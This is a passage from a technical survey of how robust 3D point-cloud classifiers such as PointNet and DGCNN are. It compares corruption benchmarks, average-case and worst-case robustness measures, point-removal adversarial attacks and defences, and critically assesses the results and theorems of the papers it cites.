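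The distinction between random and local point loss matters particularly for PointNet. When half of a cloud's points disappear at random, a given point and its 20 nearest neighbours all disappear about once in two million cases, whereas local loss always removes such groups.

### ImageNet-C and blanked patches

The point-cloud suites are modelled on ImageNet-C, an image-classification benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as heavy compression. Nearly all of them alter every pixel slightly, so the results provide little evidence of robustness when a budget limits the number of pixels changed. Impulse noise is the closest to that setting, because it sets a random share of the colour values to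 their extremes.

Random patch removal is a closer counterpart to deleting points. The evaluator divides a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and blanks a random share of them. Naseer and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) that their best network still classified about 60% of ImageNet images correctly with 80% of each image blanked.

That removes about 40,000 pixels in whole patches, so the other 39 patches keep their edges and textures. If the same number of pixels were removed one by one at random, a given 3×3 block would have about a one in two million chance of surviving intact. Two random tests that remove the same number of pixels can therefore leave very different amounts of usable information.

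### Mean corruption error

A suite with 75 test sets produces 75 accuracy figures per network, and most authors reduce them to one. Let $e_{c,s}$ be the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $b_{c,s}$ the error rate of a fixed baseline network. The corruption error for one type, and the *mean corruption error* (mCE) over $C$ types, are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} e_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} b_{c,s}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

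Lower is better, and the baseline scores exactly 1. ImageNet-C uses the early image network AlexNet as its baseline, and Ren and colleagues use DGCNN. Dividing by the baseline stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the mean. These are some of the results on ModelNet-C:

| Network | Random loss | Local loss | Random added points | Jitter | Rotation | mCE (all seven) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
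| DGCNN (baseline) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PointNet | 0.500 | 1.072 | 2.980 | 0.642 | 1.902 | 1.422 |
| PointNet++ | 0.641 | 1.802 | 0.614 | 1.177 | 1.405 | 1.072 |
| SimpleView | 1.242 | 1.357 | 0.983 | 0.715 | 1.316 | 1.047 |
| PCT | 0.528 | 1.000 | 0.780 | 0.870 | 1.042 | 0.925 |

PointNet++ applies small PointNets to local neighbourhoods, SimpleView classifies 2D projections of the point cloud, and PCT uses attention, which lets the features computed for each point depend on all the other points.

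PointNet has the worst mCE of the ten architectures in the comparison, although it makes only half as many errors as DGCNN under random loss. Much of its high mCE comes from random added points, where it makes 2.98 times as many errors as DGCNN. The theorem from the previous section may explain why. An added point is harmless to PointNet if it raises no pooled maximum, but points at many positions away from the surface do raise one. Qi and colleagues' good result with outliers came from networks trained on outliers, which the rules of ModelNet-C forbid. On the two kinds of point removal alone, PointNet's error ratio averages 0.786, the third best of the ten.

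Adding up the error rates across severities hides how error changes with severity. Suppose the baseline's error rates at the five severities are 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60%, and a new network's are 10, 20, 25, 25 and 40%. Both sums are 120, so the new network's corruption error is 1. Yet it makes twice as many errors as the baseline at the two mildest severities, which may be the only ones its users encounter.

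The choice of baseline can also reverse a ranking. For example, suppose the baseline has error rates of 10% and 50% on two corruptions. Network X has error rates of 20% and 50%, so its mCE is 1.5. Network Y has error rates of 10% and 75%, so its mCE is 1.25 and it ranks ahead of X, even though its average error rate is 42.5% and X's is 35%.

Plain averages can hide large differences between classifiers. In *RobustPointSet*, PointNet averages 62.0% and DGCNN 61.3%, but DGCNN scores 39 points higher on the occlusion set and PointNet scores 51 points higher on the sparse set. Both averages also include accuracy on intact objects; without it, they drop to 57.5% and 56.1%.

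Average accuracy over random draws does not show how failures are spread over the objects. ModelNet40-C stores one altered copy of each object for each corruption type and severity, which is enough to estimate average accuracy well (the standard error is about 0.8 points at 80%) but not to measure this spread. For example, a classifier that fails on every draw for 10% of the objects and never for the rest would score 90%, and so would one that fails on a random 10% of draws for every object. If the evaluator makes ten draws per object and counts only the objects classified correctly on all ten, the first classifier still scores 90%, but the second scores about 35%.

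Training can greatly lower mCE. Ren and colleagues trained DGCNN on deformed objects and on mixtures of two objects, which cut its mCE from 1.000 to 0.590. The same training brought PointNet only to 1.180 and lowered its accuracy on intact objects from 90.7% to 88.4%. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training*, instead delete the points that contribute most to the correct label and train on what remains. They report better scores on ModelNet-C and PointCloud-C with no loss on intact clouds. This shows that training on deliberately chosen deletions can help a classifier handle random damage, although the scores are still averages over that damage.

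### Rotation against noise: ten architectures compared

Some newer networks describe each point by its distances and angles relative to its neighbours, which do not change when the object turns. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, tested whether this design has drawbacks. They compared ten architectures, including three rotation-invariant ones, on two datasets of computer-modelled objects and three of real scans, under rotation, noise and occlusion.

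Their main measure is not accuracy. Before it assigns a label, each network turns the cloud into an *embedding*, a list of numbers $z(x)$. Chowdhury and colleagues measure how much further the embedding moves from the original when mild damage becomes harsh:

$$D = \cos\big(z(x), z(x_{\text{mild}})\big) - \cos\big(z(x), z(x_{\text{harsh}})\big)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For noise, "mild" and "harsh" mean standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.05. For rotation, they mean 80 and 120 degrees.

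On ModelNet40, two of the invariant networks, RIConv and RIConv++, had an average drift of less than 0.001 under rotation about the vertical axis, compared with 0.259 for PointNet. Under noise, the order reversed. RIConv++ drifted by 0.537 and RIConv by 0.447, compared with 0.143 for PointNet and 0.105 for DGCNN. The three invariant networks ranked best on rotation, but among the lowest on noise in four of the five datasets. The exception was S3DIS, a set of building scans, where PointNet++ was the most fragile.

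The statistical tests are stricter than is usual in this field, but limited in scope. For each network, dataset and type of damage, one test checks whether the damage moves the embedding at all, using enough objects to detect an average drift of 0.05. Comparisons between families of networks rely on effect sizes and a general test for differences, without separate powered tests for each pair. Drift is also measured relative to damage that may already be severe. For rotation about one axis, PointNet's drift was −0.210, so its embedding was closer to the original at 120 degrees than at 80. Rankings by drift still agree closely with rankings by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98.

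The team then retrained all ten networks to give similar embeddings for an object and its rotated, noisy or partly hidden copies, and tested them on ten classes of ModelNet40-C. Average accuracy rose from 36.4% to 49.8% on simulated laser scans and from 43.4% to 53.9% on occlusion. It fell slightly, from 29.9% to 28.5%, on background points, which were unlike anything in the training.

The pattern of missing points also matters when networks have not been trained for it. Before retraining, the networks averaged 88.1% when random clusters were missing and 43.4% when a whole side was hidden. The two tests remove different numbers of points, so the gap does not measure the effect of the pattern alone, but a high score on random clusters clearly does not predict a high score on hidden sides.

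The best network changed with the random training seed. PointNet++ led in two of the three runs, and PointMLP and RIConv++ tied for first in the other. PointNet++ averaged 82.3% across the runs with a spread of 2.0 points, so a lead of one or two points in a single-run benchmark may be luck.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

An evaluator can count the inputs whose probabilistic robustness $p_i$ (the chance of a correct label after a random allowed change) is at least $1-\rho$ for a small tolerance $\rho$:

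$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[p_i \ge 1-\rho\right]$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, an input passes if at most 1% of random changes cause an error. With $\rho = 0$, it passes if no change that the distribution can produce causes an error. For point removal, the number of possible removals is finite, so accuracy at $\rho = 0$ is worst-case accuracy over those removals.

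Average accuracy gives only a weak lower bound on ProbAcc(0.01), the share of inputs that fail at most 1% of the time under random changes. If average accuracy is 99.9%, at most a tenth of the inputs can fail more often than that, so ProbAcc(0.01) is at least 90%. If average accuracy is 99% or lower, the same argument gives no useful lower bound.

Robey and colleagues introduced a training method for this goal in 2022, and a chapter of Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) covers it. Ordinary training with random noise minimises the average loss over random changes, and adversarial training minimises the loss at the most damaging change that a search finds. Their method minimises the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of random changes. With 20 draws per image and $\rho = 0.1$, CVaR is the average of the two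 largest losses. It equals the mean loss at $\rho = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $\rho$ shrinks. The average of the worst 10% of losses is never below the point where that 10% begins, so keeping CVaR under a limit at $\rho = 0.1$ also keeps at least 90% of the losses under it.

Rice and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case*, move between the two ends with a single exponent $q$. If $\ell(x')$ is the loss on a changed input, they measure

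$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[\ell(x')^q\right]\right)^{1/q}$$

The $q$-norm of the loss over random changes equals the average loss at $q = 1$ and approaches the largest loss as $q$ grows. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and one change in 10,000 causes an error, the norm is 0.0001 at $q = 1$, 0.01 at $q = 2$ and 0.1 at $q = 4$. A large $q$ gives rare errors more weight, but simple sampling will still usually miss them. Rice and colleagues therefore use a Markov chain, a sequence of linked random steps, that tends to move towards changes with high loss.

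A third option is to treat the corruption distribution itself as uncertain. For sets such as point clouds, *Distributionally Robust Set Representation Learning Under Inference-Time Element Corruption* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the worst *expected* loss over a family of plausible corruption distributions. If the family has one member, this is the average case. If the family includes distributions that always produce one particular change, it is the worst case over those changes. Searching the full family takes too much computation, so the training method searches only over blends of the embeddings of similar objects. The network is therefore not trained against the most damaging removal of $k$ points.

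### Results from PRBench

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 ways of training image classifiers, with 229 trained models on seven datasets. The changes in this benchmark are small and touch every pixel, so the numbers do not carry over to a budget of a few pixels. They do show how far the measures can disagree. These are results for ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1:

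| Training | Accuracy on intact images | Lowest accuracy under attack | Mean $p_i$, correct images only | ProbAcc(0.01), correct images only | ProbAcc(0.01), all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

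Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and does so better than methods designed for that purpose. Their scores exclude images that the network misclassifies before any change. The last column counts those images as failures by multiplying ProbAcc by the accuracy on unchanged images. By that measure, adversarial training ranks last and training with random noise ranks first.

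They defend excluding misclassified images on the grounds that a network can be "robustly wrong", and they report that the code of Robey and colleagues appears to include these images. The objection is sound if the score counts any unchanged prediction as a success. If the score is based on the true label, images that stay wrong count as failures. The figure for all images is the relevant one for a user who needs correct answers.

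The case for adversarial training is stronger when the noise is larger. With changes of up to 0.12, the mean $p_i$ is 47.1% for the standard network and 94.9% for the adversarially trained one. Counting all images, the figures are about 45% and 80%. The type of noise also matters. At the same setting, the standard network's mean $p_i$ is 47.1% under uniform noise and 29.8% under Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

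In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) applied the same protocol to PathMNIST, a dataset of bowel tissue images in nine classes. They tested two networks under six corruptions, including motion blur and changes in brightness. ResNet-18 labelled 90.7% of intact images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.0% when the image was out of focus and 40.2% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was barely better under motion blur, at 40.7%. They describe probabilistic robustness as more practical than worst-case robustness, but they report no attack for comparison and do not state how many draws each figure is based on.

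### How many draws are enough

Suppose an evaluator makes $n$ independent random changes to one input and sees no error. If the true failure rate is $q$, the probability of this is $(1-q)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, a classifier that makes no errors in 10,000 random draws probably has a failure rate below 0.03%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 draws without an error, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single error in 10,000 draws raises the upper limit from 0.03% to 0.047%.

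The rule applies only to the distribution that produced the draws. If the evaluator spreads the draws over many inputs, it bounds only the average failure rate across those inputs. With one draw for each of 10,000 images and no failures, the average failure rate is probably below 0.03%. A hundred of those images could still fail 3% of the time each, and the test would miss all of them about once in 21 attempts.

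The bound also does not rule out a successful attack. There are about $3 \times 10^{85}$ ways to remove 50 points from a cloud of 1,024. At a failure rate of 0.03%, about $10^{82}$ of them would cause a failure, and an attacker needs to find only one. The cloud with five vital points from the previous section would have a 99.8% chance of passing 10,000 random removals of 50 points.

### Can a high-probability requirement replace the worst case?

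The main argument for replacing worst-case accuracy with a probability of error is that many users need a low risk of error, and guaranteeing zero risk may be impossible or impractical. In PRBench, adversarial training lowered accuracy on intact images by 11 percentage points. A probability is also easier to measure than worst-case accuracy, which searches and proofs can usually only bound. Ren and colleagues add that attacks are the wrong test for natural damage, because the points a sensor loses are not chosen to cause errors.

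These arguments depend on knowing the distribution. Rain, dirt and hidden surfaces do not delete points independently, and the gap between the results for random clusters and hidden sides suggests how wrong a distribution chosen for convenience can be. Small failure rates can also add up. At ten scans per second, a laser scanner makes 36,000 scans an hour, so a failure rate of 0.03% per scan means about 11 errors an hour. These errors would probably come in bursts, because consecutive scans look alike, and bursts are harder for the rest of the system to correct than isolated errors.

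The 99% requirement does not measure robustness to an attacker, who chooses changes deliberately rather than drawing them from the evaluator's distribution. In PRBench, the standard network meets the requirement on 85.2% of all test images but classifies none correctly under the strongest attack.

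## Searches for the most damaging points to remove

Random tests rarely find a damaging group of points, and testing every group takes too long beyond three or four points. Practical searches therefore remove points step by step, using the network's response to choose each one. The results below are accuracies under these attacks, so they are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

### Iterative Salience Occlusion

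The search that cut PointNet's accuracy to 17.9% is Iterative Salience Occlusion. Wicker and Kwiatkowska run it on one object at a time:

1. Compute the critical set of the current cloud.
2. Rank the critical points by their influence on the features, in an order that the search has not used before.
3. Go down the list. Delete a point if the network's confidence in the correct label falls or stays the same, and keep the point if confidence rises. Stop as soon as the label changes.
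4. If the list runs out first, compute the critical set of the smaller cloud and continue from there.
5. Once the label is wrong, put the deleted points back one at a time. Leave a point in if the label stays wrong, and delete it again if the correct label returns.
6. If time remains, start again from the intact cloud with a new order.

Step 5 matters because many deletions don't contribute to the final error. If the label changes after 40 deletions and restoring 14 of those points doesn't correct it, the final count is 26 deletions.

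VoxNet needs a different definition of the critical set, because every occupied cell has some influence on the network's features. Wicker and Kwiatkowska define the set as the most influential 25% of the input.

Some objects are misclassified after very few deletions. PointNet labelled a man in a winter coat and beanie as a plant after the search removed 32 of 2,048 points, and a car as a sofa after it removed 26. VoxNet misclassified the same car after the search removed 56 points, whereas random removal took 1,385. These are hand-picked examples, so they do not show how often so few deletions are enough.

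For the main comparison, they retrained both networks and sampled 200 test objects for each one. The search had 2 seconds per object on ModelNet10, a ten-category version of ModelNet40, and 5 seconds on ModelNet40. The table gives accuracy in percent after random removal and after the search:

| Network | Dataset | Intact | 25% random | 25% search | 50% random | 50% search | 75% random | 75% search |
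|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxNet | ModelNet10 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 1.0 | 66.9 | 0 | 51.9 | 0 |
| VoxNet | ModelNet40 | 76.1 | 60.9 | 0 | 39.1 | 0 | 12.3 | 0 |
| VoxNet | KITTI | 71.5 | 55.5 | 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 |
| PointNet | ModelNet10 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 27 | 83.0 | 5 | 79.2 | 0 |
| PointNet | ModelNet40 | 82.5 | 79.4 | 17.9 | 78.2 | 4.1 | 74.3 | 0 |
| PointNet | KITTI | 73.0 | 72.5 | 49.5 | 72.0 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 0 |

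VoxNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 can fall to 0% after the loss of at most 6.5% of the occupied input. The paper's abstract applies this result to "these networks", but it comes only from that pairing of network and dataset. PointNet on ModelNet40 kept 17.9% accuracy after losing a quarter of its points and 4.1% after losing half. On ModelNet10, VoxNet still had 1.0% accuracy after losing 25%.

Two other summary claims are too broad. Wicker and Kwiatkowska write that every model fell below 10% once the search could remove half the data, but PointNet on KITTI still had 37.5%. They also write that random removal overestimates robustness by around 60%. At the 25% removal level, the gap between the two tests ranges from 23 percentage points (PointNet on KITTI) to 71 (VoxNet on ModelNet10) and averages 55.

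The zeros in the table are the strongest results, because no better search could lower them. VoxNet's worst-case accuracy on those ModelNet40 objects is therefore 0% at a budget of 6.5%. The 49.5% for PointNet on KITTI is harder to interpret. The network may be harder to fool because three labels leave fewer wrong answers, but a longer search might also have found more errors.

An attacker does not need the network's weights to get these results. On KITTI, Wicker and Kwiatkowska also ran a black-box version, which finds the critical points by deleting each point in turn and checking whether the output changes. It produced identical accuracies at all three levels but was slower, averaging 24.3 seconds per object instead of 5.1 for PointNet, and 1.4 seconds instead of 1.2 for VoxNet.

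### Gaps in the two theorems

The paper backs the search with two theorems, both of which have gaps. According to the black-box theorem, one can compute PointNet's critical set from its outputs alone if no weight in the later layers is zero. According to the optimality theorem, a search that tries every order finds the smallest damaging removal, if one exists.

The proof of the black-box theorem assumes that the output changes if and only if the pooled features change. Deleting a non-critical point changes no pooled feature, so it cannot change the output. But a deletion can change the pooled features without changing the output, even when all weights are non-zero. For example, if a deletion moves a ReLU unit's weighted sum from −1.1 to −1.2, the unit outputs zero both times. Two changes can also cancel, for example when a point supplies two features that fall by the same amount and have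 opposite weights.

The black-box method can therefore miss critical points, though it never adds false ones. Ties cause no additional errors, because the definition of the critical set already excludes tied points. Removing a missed point by itself doesn't change the output, so the omission probably matters little in practice, which is consistent with the identical KITTI results. But the point may still matter when removed together with others.

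The optimality theorem has more serious problems:

- **Ties.** Two points that tie for a maximum are not critical, so the search may never try either of them, even if deleting both would cause an error. Ties at zero are harmless. A feature that is zero at every point stays at zero after any deletion.
- **The confidence rule.** Suppose the network's confidence is 0.90, deleting point p or point q alone raises it to 0.95, and deleting both lowers it to 0.20. The search rejects the first deletion in either order and never reaches the damaging pair.
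- **Stored results.** The printed procedure resets the cloud before it tries the next order and does not save the best removal so far. It needs an extra line to do so, a change that Wicker and Kwiatkowska themselves suggest for timed runs.

The optimality theorem can fail even without ties or rising confidence, because the printed procedure recomputes the critical set only after going through the whole list. For example, in the four-point cloud from the theory section, points a, b and c give the pooled features 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and point d is not critical. Suppose the network is correct when feature 1 is above 0.5 and the three features sum to more than 1.65, and that its confidence never rises when a feature falls.

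Deleting a and d lowers feature 1 to 0.3 and causes an error, so the minimal change is 2. The search starts with the list a, b, c. No single deletion and no pair from this list causes an error, so the search deletes all three in every order. This leaves only d, whose features add up to 1.6, and the network makes an error. Putting back any one of the three corrects the label, so step 5 restores nothing. The search therefore returns three points and never tests deleting d.

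A corrected version would count every point that attains a maximum as critical, recompute the critical set after each deletion, drop the confidence rule, and save the smallest removal it finds. For PointNet, this version is exact if it tries every sequence of deletions, by the one-at-a-time argument from the theory section. VoxNet needs a further change because a damaging removal may include cells outside the most influential 25%.

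None of this affects the table much, since the timed runs were far from exhaustive. A critical set of 475 points can be ordered in more than $10^{1066}$ ways. At 1,000 clouds per second, five seconds allows about 5,000 evaluations, or roughly ten passes through the list. The optimality guarantee would not have applied to those runs even if the theorem were correct, but the errors that the search found are still real.

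### Ranking points by the gradient

Iterative Salience Occlusion evaluates the network for every deletion it considers. Zheng and colleagues use one gradient calculation for the whole cloud to estimate the effect of removing each point, so they need far fewer evaluations.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can't directly measure the effect of deleting a point. The method therefore replaces deletion with a shift towards the centre of the cloud. Points on the surface describe the object's shape, while a point at the centre should carry almost no information about it. A test of this substitution used thousands of pairs of clouds. One cloud in each pair lacked 100 of its 1,024 points, and the other had those 100 points moved to the centre. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of pairs, whether the 100 points were chosen at random, by furthest-point selection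 or by the new scores.

Let $x_c$ be the centre, whose coordinates are the medians of the points' coordinates, and let $r_i$ be the distance of point $i$ from it. If $L$ is the classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, then the slope of the loss along the line from the centre through the point is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}} \cdot \frac{x_{ij} - x_{cj}}{r_i}$$

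and the point's saliency score is

$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\; r_i^{\,1+\alpha}$$

A positive score means that moving the point inwards raises the loss, so the point supports the correct label. The score includes a power of $r_i$ because Zheng and colleagues measure a point's position by $r_i^{-\alpha}$ instead of $r_i$. With $\alpha = 0$, the score would be a linear estimate of how much the loss rises if the point moves to the centre. They set $\alpha = 1$, which gives distant points more weight. If two points have the same slope and one is twice as far from the centre, the farther point scores four times as high.

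In a PointNet without the alignment networks, any point outside the critical set has a score of zero. Such a point supplies no maximum, so moving it slightly changes no pooled feature and its gradient is zero. The score also ranks the critical points by their effect on the loss, but it cannot reflect which point will supply a feature after the current one is removed.

The search therefore recalculates the scores as it goes. It deletes the five points with the highest scores, computes a new centre and new scores for the remaining cloud, and repeats. Removing 200 points takes 40 gradient calculations. (Anyone who implements the method should follow the paper's text, because the printed pseudocode swaps the rules for removing high-scoring and low-scoring points.)

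The table gives accuracy after 200 of 1,024 points are removed. The second dataset, 3D-MNIST, consists of handwritten digits converted to point clouds. Random results given as a range cover removals of up to 200 points.

| Network | ModelNet40, random | ModelNet40, highest scores | 3D-MNIST, random | 3D-MNIST, highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7% | 44.3% | 94.8% | 49.2% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% | 95–96% | 59.5% |
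| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% | 96–97% | 76.4% |

On both 3D-MNIST and ModelNet40, removing points by gradient ranking lowered PointNet's accuracy far more than the best strategy based on the critical set, which left accuracy at 80.0% on 3D-MNIST. Removing 600 points from each ModelNet40 cloud by gradient ranking reduced PointNet's accuracy to nearly zero, while removing points at random left it above 80%.

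Zheng and colleagues conclude that DGCNN is the most robust of the three networks, and they suggest that its use of local structure compensates for missing points. The results could also mean that the search works less well on DGCNN. The check with pairs of clouds used only PointNet. Shifting a point to the centre may differ more from deleting it in DGCNN, because the shifted point still becomes a neighbour of other points there. Deciding between the two explanations would require a second, unrelated search on DGCNN.

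The search also underestimates the possible damage because it never puts a point back and does not stop at the first error. An object that PointNet misclassifies after 150 deletions but classifies correctly after 200 counts as correct at 200. Recording the first error for each object would give an equal or lower attacked accuracy without extra computation.

Deleting the points with the *lowest* scores raised PointNet's ModelNet40 accuracy to 91.4%, with similar gains for the other two networks. The loss in the formula depends on the true label, so a user who does not know the label cannot compute the scores and use them to clean up noisy input.

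### The fewest points to move or add

Both searches above delete points. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, look instead for the smallest number of points to move. Let $a_i$ be 1 if point $i$ moves and 0 if it stays, and let $e_i$ be its displacement. The changed cloud $P'$ has its points at $p_i + a_i e_i$, and the search tries to solve

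$$\min_{a,\,E}\;\; \lambda_1 \lVert a \rVert_0 + \lambda_2\, D(P, P') \quad \text{such that the label changes}$$

Here $E$ is the set of displacements, $\lVert a \rVert_0$ is the number of moved points, and $D$ is a distance between the two clouds, such as the Hausdorff distance. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control the trade-off between moving few points and moving them short distances.

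The number of moved points changes in jumps, so gradients cannot reduce it directly. Kim and colleagues let each $a_i$ take any value from 0 to 1 and replace the count with the sum of these values. They also replace the condition on the label with a penalty on how far the correct label's score exceeds the highest score of any other label. The search starts with each $a_i$ set randomly close to 0 or 1 and takes 250 gradient steps. Afterward, every point with $a_i$ above zero counts as moved.

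The same method can add points. It first places up to $K$ new points exactly on top of existing ones, which leaves PointNet's output unchanged, and then moves only these copies.

On ModelNet40, the attack succeeded on more than 89% of objects by changing about 41 of the 1,024 points (4%). On ScanObjectNN, a dataset of real indoor scans, it succeeded on more than 90% by changing a similar number of points. In one example, moving 15 points changed PointNet's prediction from "bed" to "glass box".

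The 4% is an average over objects, and some objects needed more, so it does not mean that PointNet's accuracy falls to about 10% at a budget of 41 points. The count for each object is an upper bound on the minimum number of points that must be moved, because the search may stop at a local optimum, and even the formula's global optimum might move extra points if that reduced the distance term.

The number of points an attacker must move to cause a misclassification is not an upper bound on the number that must be removed, because moving points gives the attacker more freedom. An object that is misclassified after 15 points are moved may still be classified correctly after any 15 are removed. Kim and colleagues compared their attack with the two removal searches, but they first converted those searches to move or add the selected points. Selection by saliency then needed about ten times as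 many points as their attack and succeeded less often. It is therefore a poor way to choose points to move, though Zheng and colleagues did not design it for that purpose.

Other attacks do not try to keep the number of changed points small. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* introduced attacks on PointNet that shift existing points slightly, scatter new ones, or add one to three small clusters shaped like a ball or an airplane. *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) shifts points to alter a cloud's pattern of connected pieces, loops and cavities, and reports success rates of up to 100% against PointNet and DGCNN. It limits how far each point can move but not how many points move, so these rates do not apply to attacks that can change only a few points.

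### Newer networks and defences

Papers from 2025 and 2026 include point removal in larger sets of attacks, usually with the saliency method. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, removed the 100 highest-scoring points from clouds of 2,048. They tested five networks, including two newer ones: CurveNet, which groups points along curves on the surface, and PointMLP, which processes local groups of points with simple layers. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 without any defence, with an attack that adds 100 points for comparison:

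| Network | Intact | 100 points removed | 100 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.0% | 87.9% | 11.6% |
| PointNet++ | 91.3% | 89.4% | 16.5% |
| DGCNN | 91.4% | 89.2% | 25.7% |
| CurveNet | 90.3% | 89.3% | 0.4% |
| PointMLP | 89.7% | 88.9% | 6.3% |

Removing 100 points lowered these networks' accuracy by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points, while adding 100 points lowered it by 66 to 90. This is probably because an attacker can add a point anywhere in space but can remove only existing points, many of which have neighbours that provide nearly the same information.

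The small losses are consistent with the earlier results. A hundred points is 4.9% of these clouds, compared with 19.5% in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, and a denser cloud has more neighbours to replace each lost point. The networks may still be vulnerable at this budget. Alonso and colleagues do not say whether they recalculated the scores between deletions, and ranking the points only once would be a weaker search. In Wicker and Kwiatkowska's examples, some PointNet errors required only about 30 deletions from a cloud of this size.

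Alonso and colleagues' main proposal is a training method that gives a network extra features describing the local surface and penalises it for changing its prediction when the object turns or shakes slightly. The method raised average accuracy across eight attacks on ModelNet40 by 20 percentage points, but the whole gain came from attacks that move or add points. Under point removal, accuracy fell slightly for four of the five networks, and the average change was −0.3 points.

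Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, compare defences against saliency-based removal on ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points. Their own defence is a small network that adjusts the position of every point before the classifier sees the cloud. The table gives accuracy after the attack:

| Defence | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Random removal of further points | 34.6% | 54.4% | 24.4% |
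| Removal of outliers | 38.6% | 60.5% | 62.6% |
| Reconstruction of the surface (IF-Defense) | 58.3% | 70.7% | 68.8% |
| Training on clouds with shifted points | 59.1% | 72.0% | 67.4% |
| Training on several attacks, including removal | 75.5% | 84.1% | 68.9% |
| APC, also trained on removal | 79.4% | 75.9% | 75.4% |

Without a defence, the three networks scored between 87.6% and 90.1% on intact clouds. The main text does not give the number of removed points, so these results cannot extend the curves from earlier studies.

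Defences that delete suspicious points do little against removal attacks, because these attacks leave none behind. Outlier removal raised PointNet's accuracy from 0.0% to 80.9% when points had been added, but only from 36.1% to 38.6% when points had been removed. Deleting more points at random lowered accuracy for all three networks. Defences that fill in missing surface or train the network on damaged clouds worked better.

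Reconstruction was much less useful on real scans. On ScanObjectNN, IF-Defense cut PointNet's accuracy on intact clouds from 80.4% to 43.3%. Under the removal attack, PointNet scored 38.7% with the defence and 45.9% without it.

The two best defences in the table trained on the same kind of removal that the test used, so their scores measure how well they handle a familiar attack. Jung and colleagues also report no search that targets APC and the classifier together. An attacker who knows about the defence would run that search, and its effect could be much larger.

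The point-removal attack in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) evidently also did not target the defence. The attack removed 200 points from each ModelNet40 cloud. The classifier was a 3D network trained to match descriptions in text and images, with IF-Defense in front of it. Its accuracy was 62.9% on intact clouds and 63.6% after the attack, whereas a search that targets the defended system and is allowed to leave a cloud intact cannot raise accuracy.

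Gu and colleagues' own method leaves the network's existing weights alone and trains a few extra input vectors, called prompts, to imitate three other models. The next table compares it with the original network and with training on attacked clouds:

| Dataset | Version | Intact | 200 points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | Original | 71.0% | 53.0% |
| ModelNet40 | Trained on attacked clouds | 90.0% | 72.5% |
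| ModelNet40 | Prompt method | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| ScanObjectNN | Original | 52.7% | 49.0% |
| ScanObjectNN | Trained on attacked clouds | 83.5% | 80.4% |
| ScanObjectNN | Prompt method | 78.8% | 77.7% |

Much of the improvement in the last column comes from higher accuracy on intact clouds. On ModelNet40, the prompt method scores 25 percentage points higher than the original network after removal, but it already scores almost 20 higher before removal. The drop in accuracy caused by removal shrinks from 18 percentage points to 12. On ScanObjectNN, training on attacked clouds gives the highest accuracy after removal, even though the prompt method's accuracy drops less.

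The saliency search is now eight years old, and these papers use it mainly as one of many tests. Their results show how well newer networks and defences withstand that search. They are much weaker evidence of worst-case accuracy, because none of the papers runs several removal searches on the same network and keeps the most damaging result for each object.

### Does the object keep its identity?

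All these scores assume that the original label is still correct after the removal, which is debatable for a lamp without its base or a cup without its handle. Zheng and colleagues found that the points their search removes always form clusters, and that people also use these parts to recognise the object. They note that people also mistook several of the damaged clouds, including a bench that lost only 5% of its points, for other objects.

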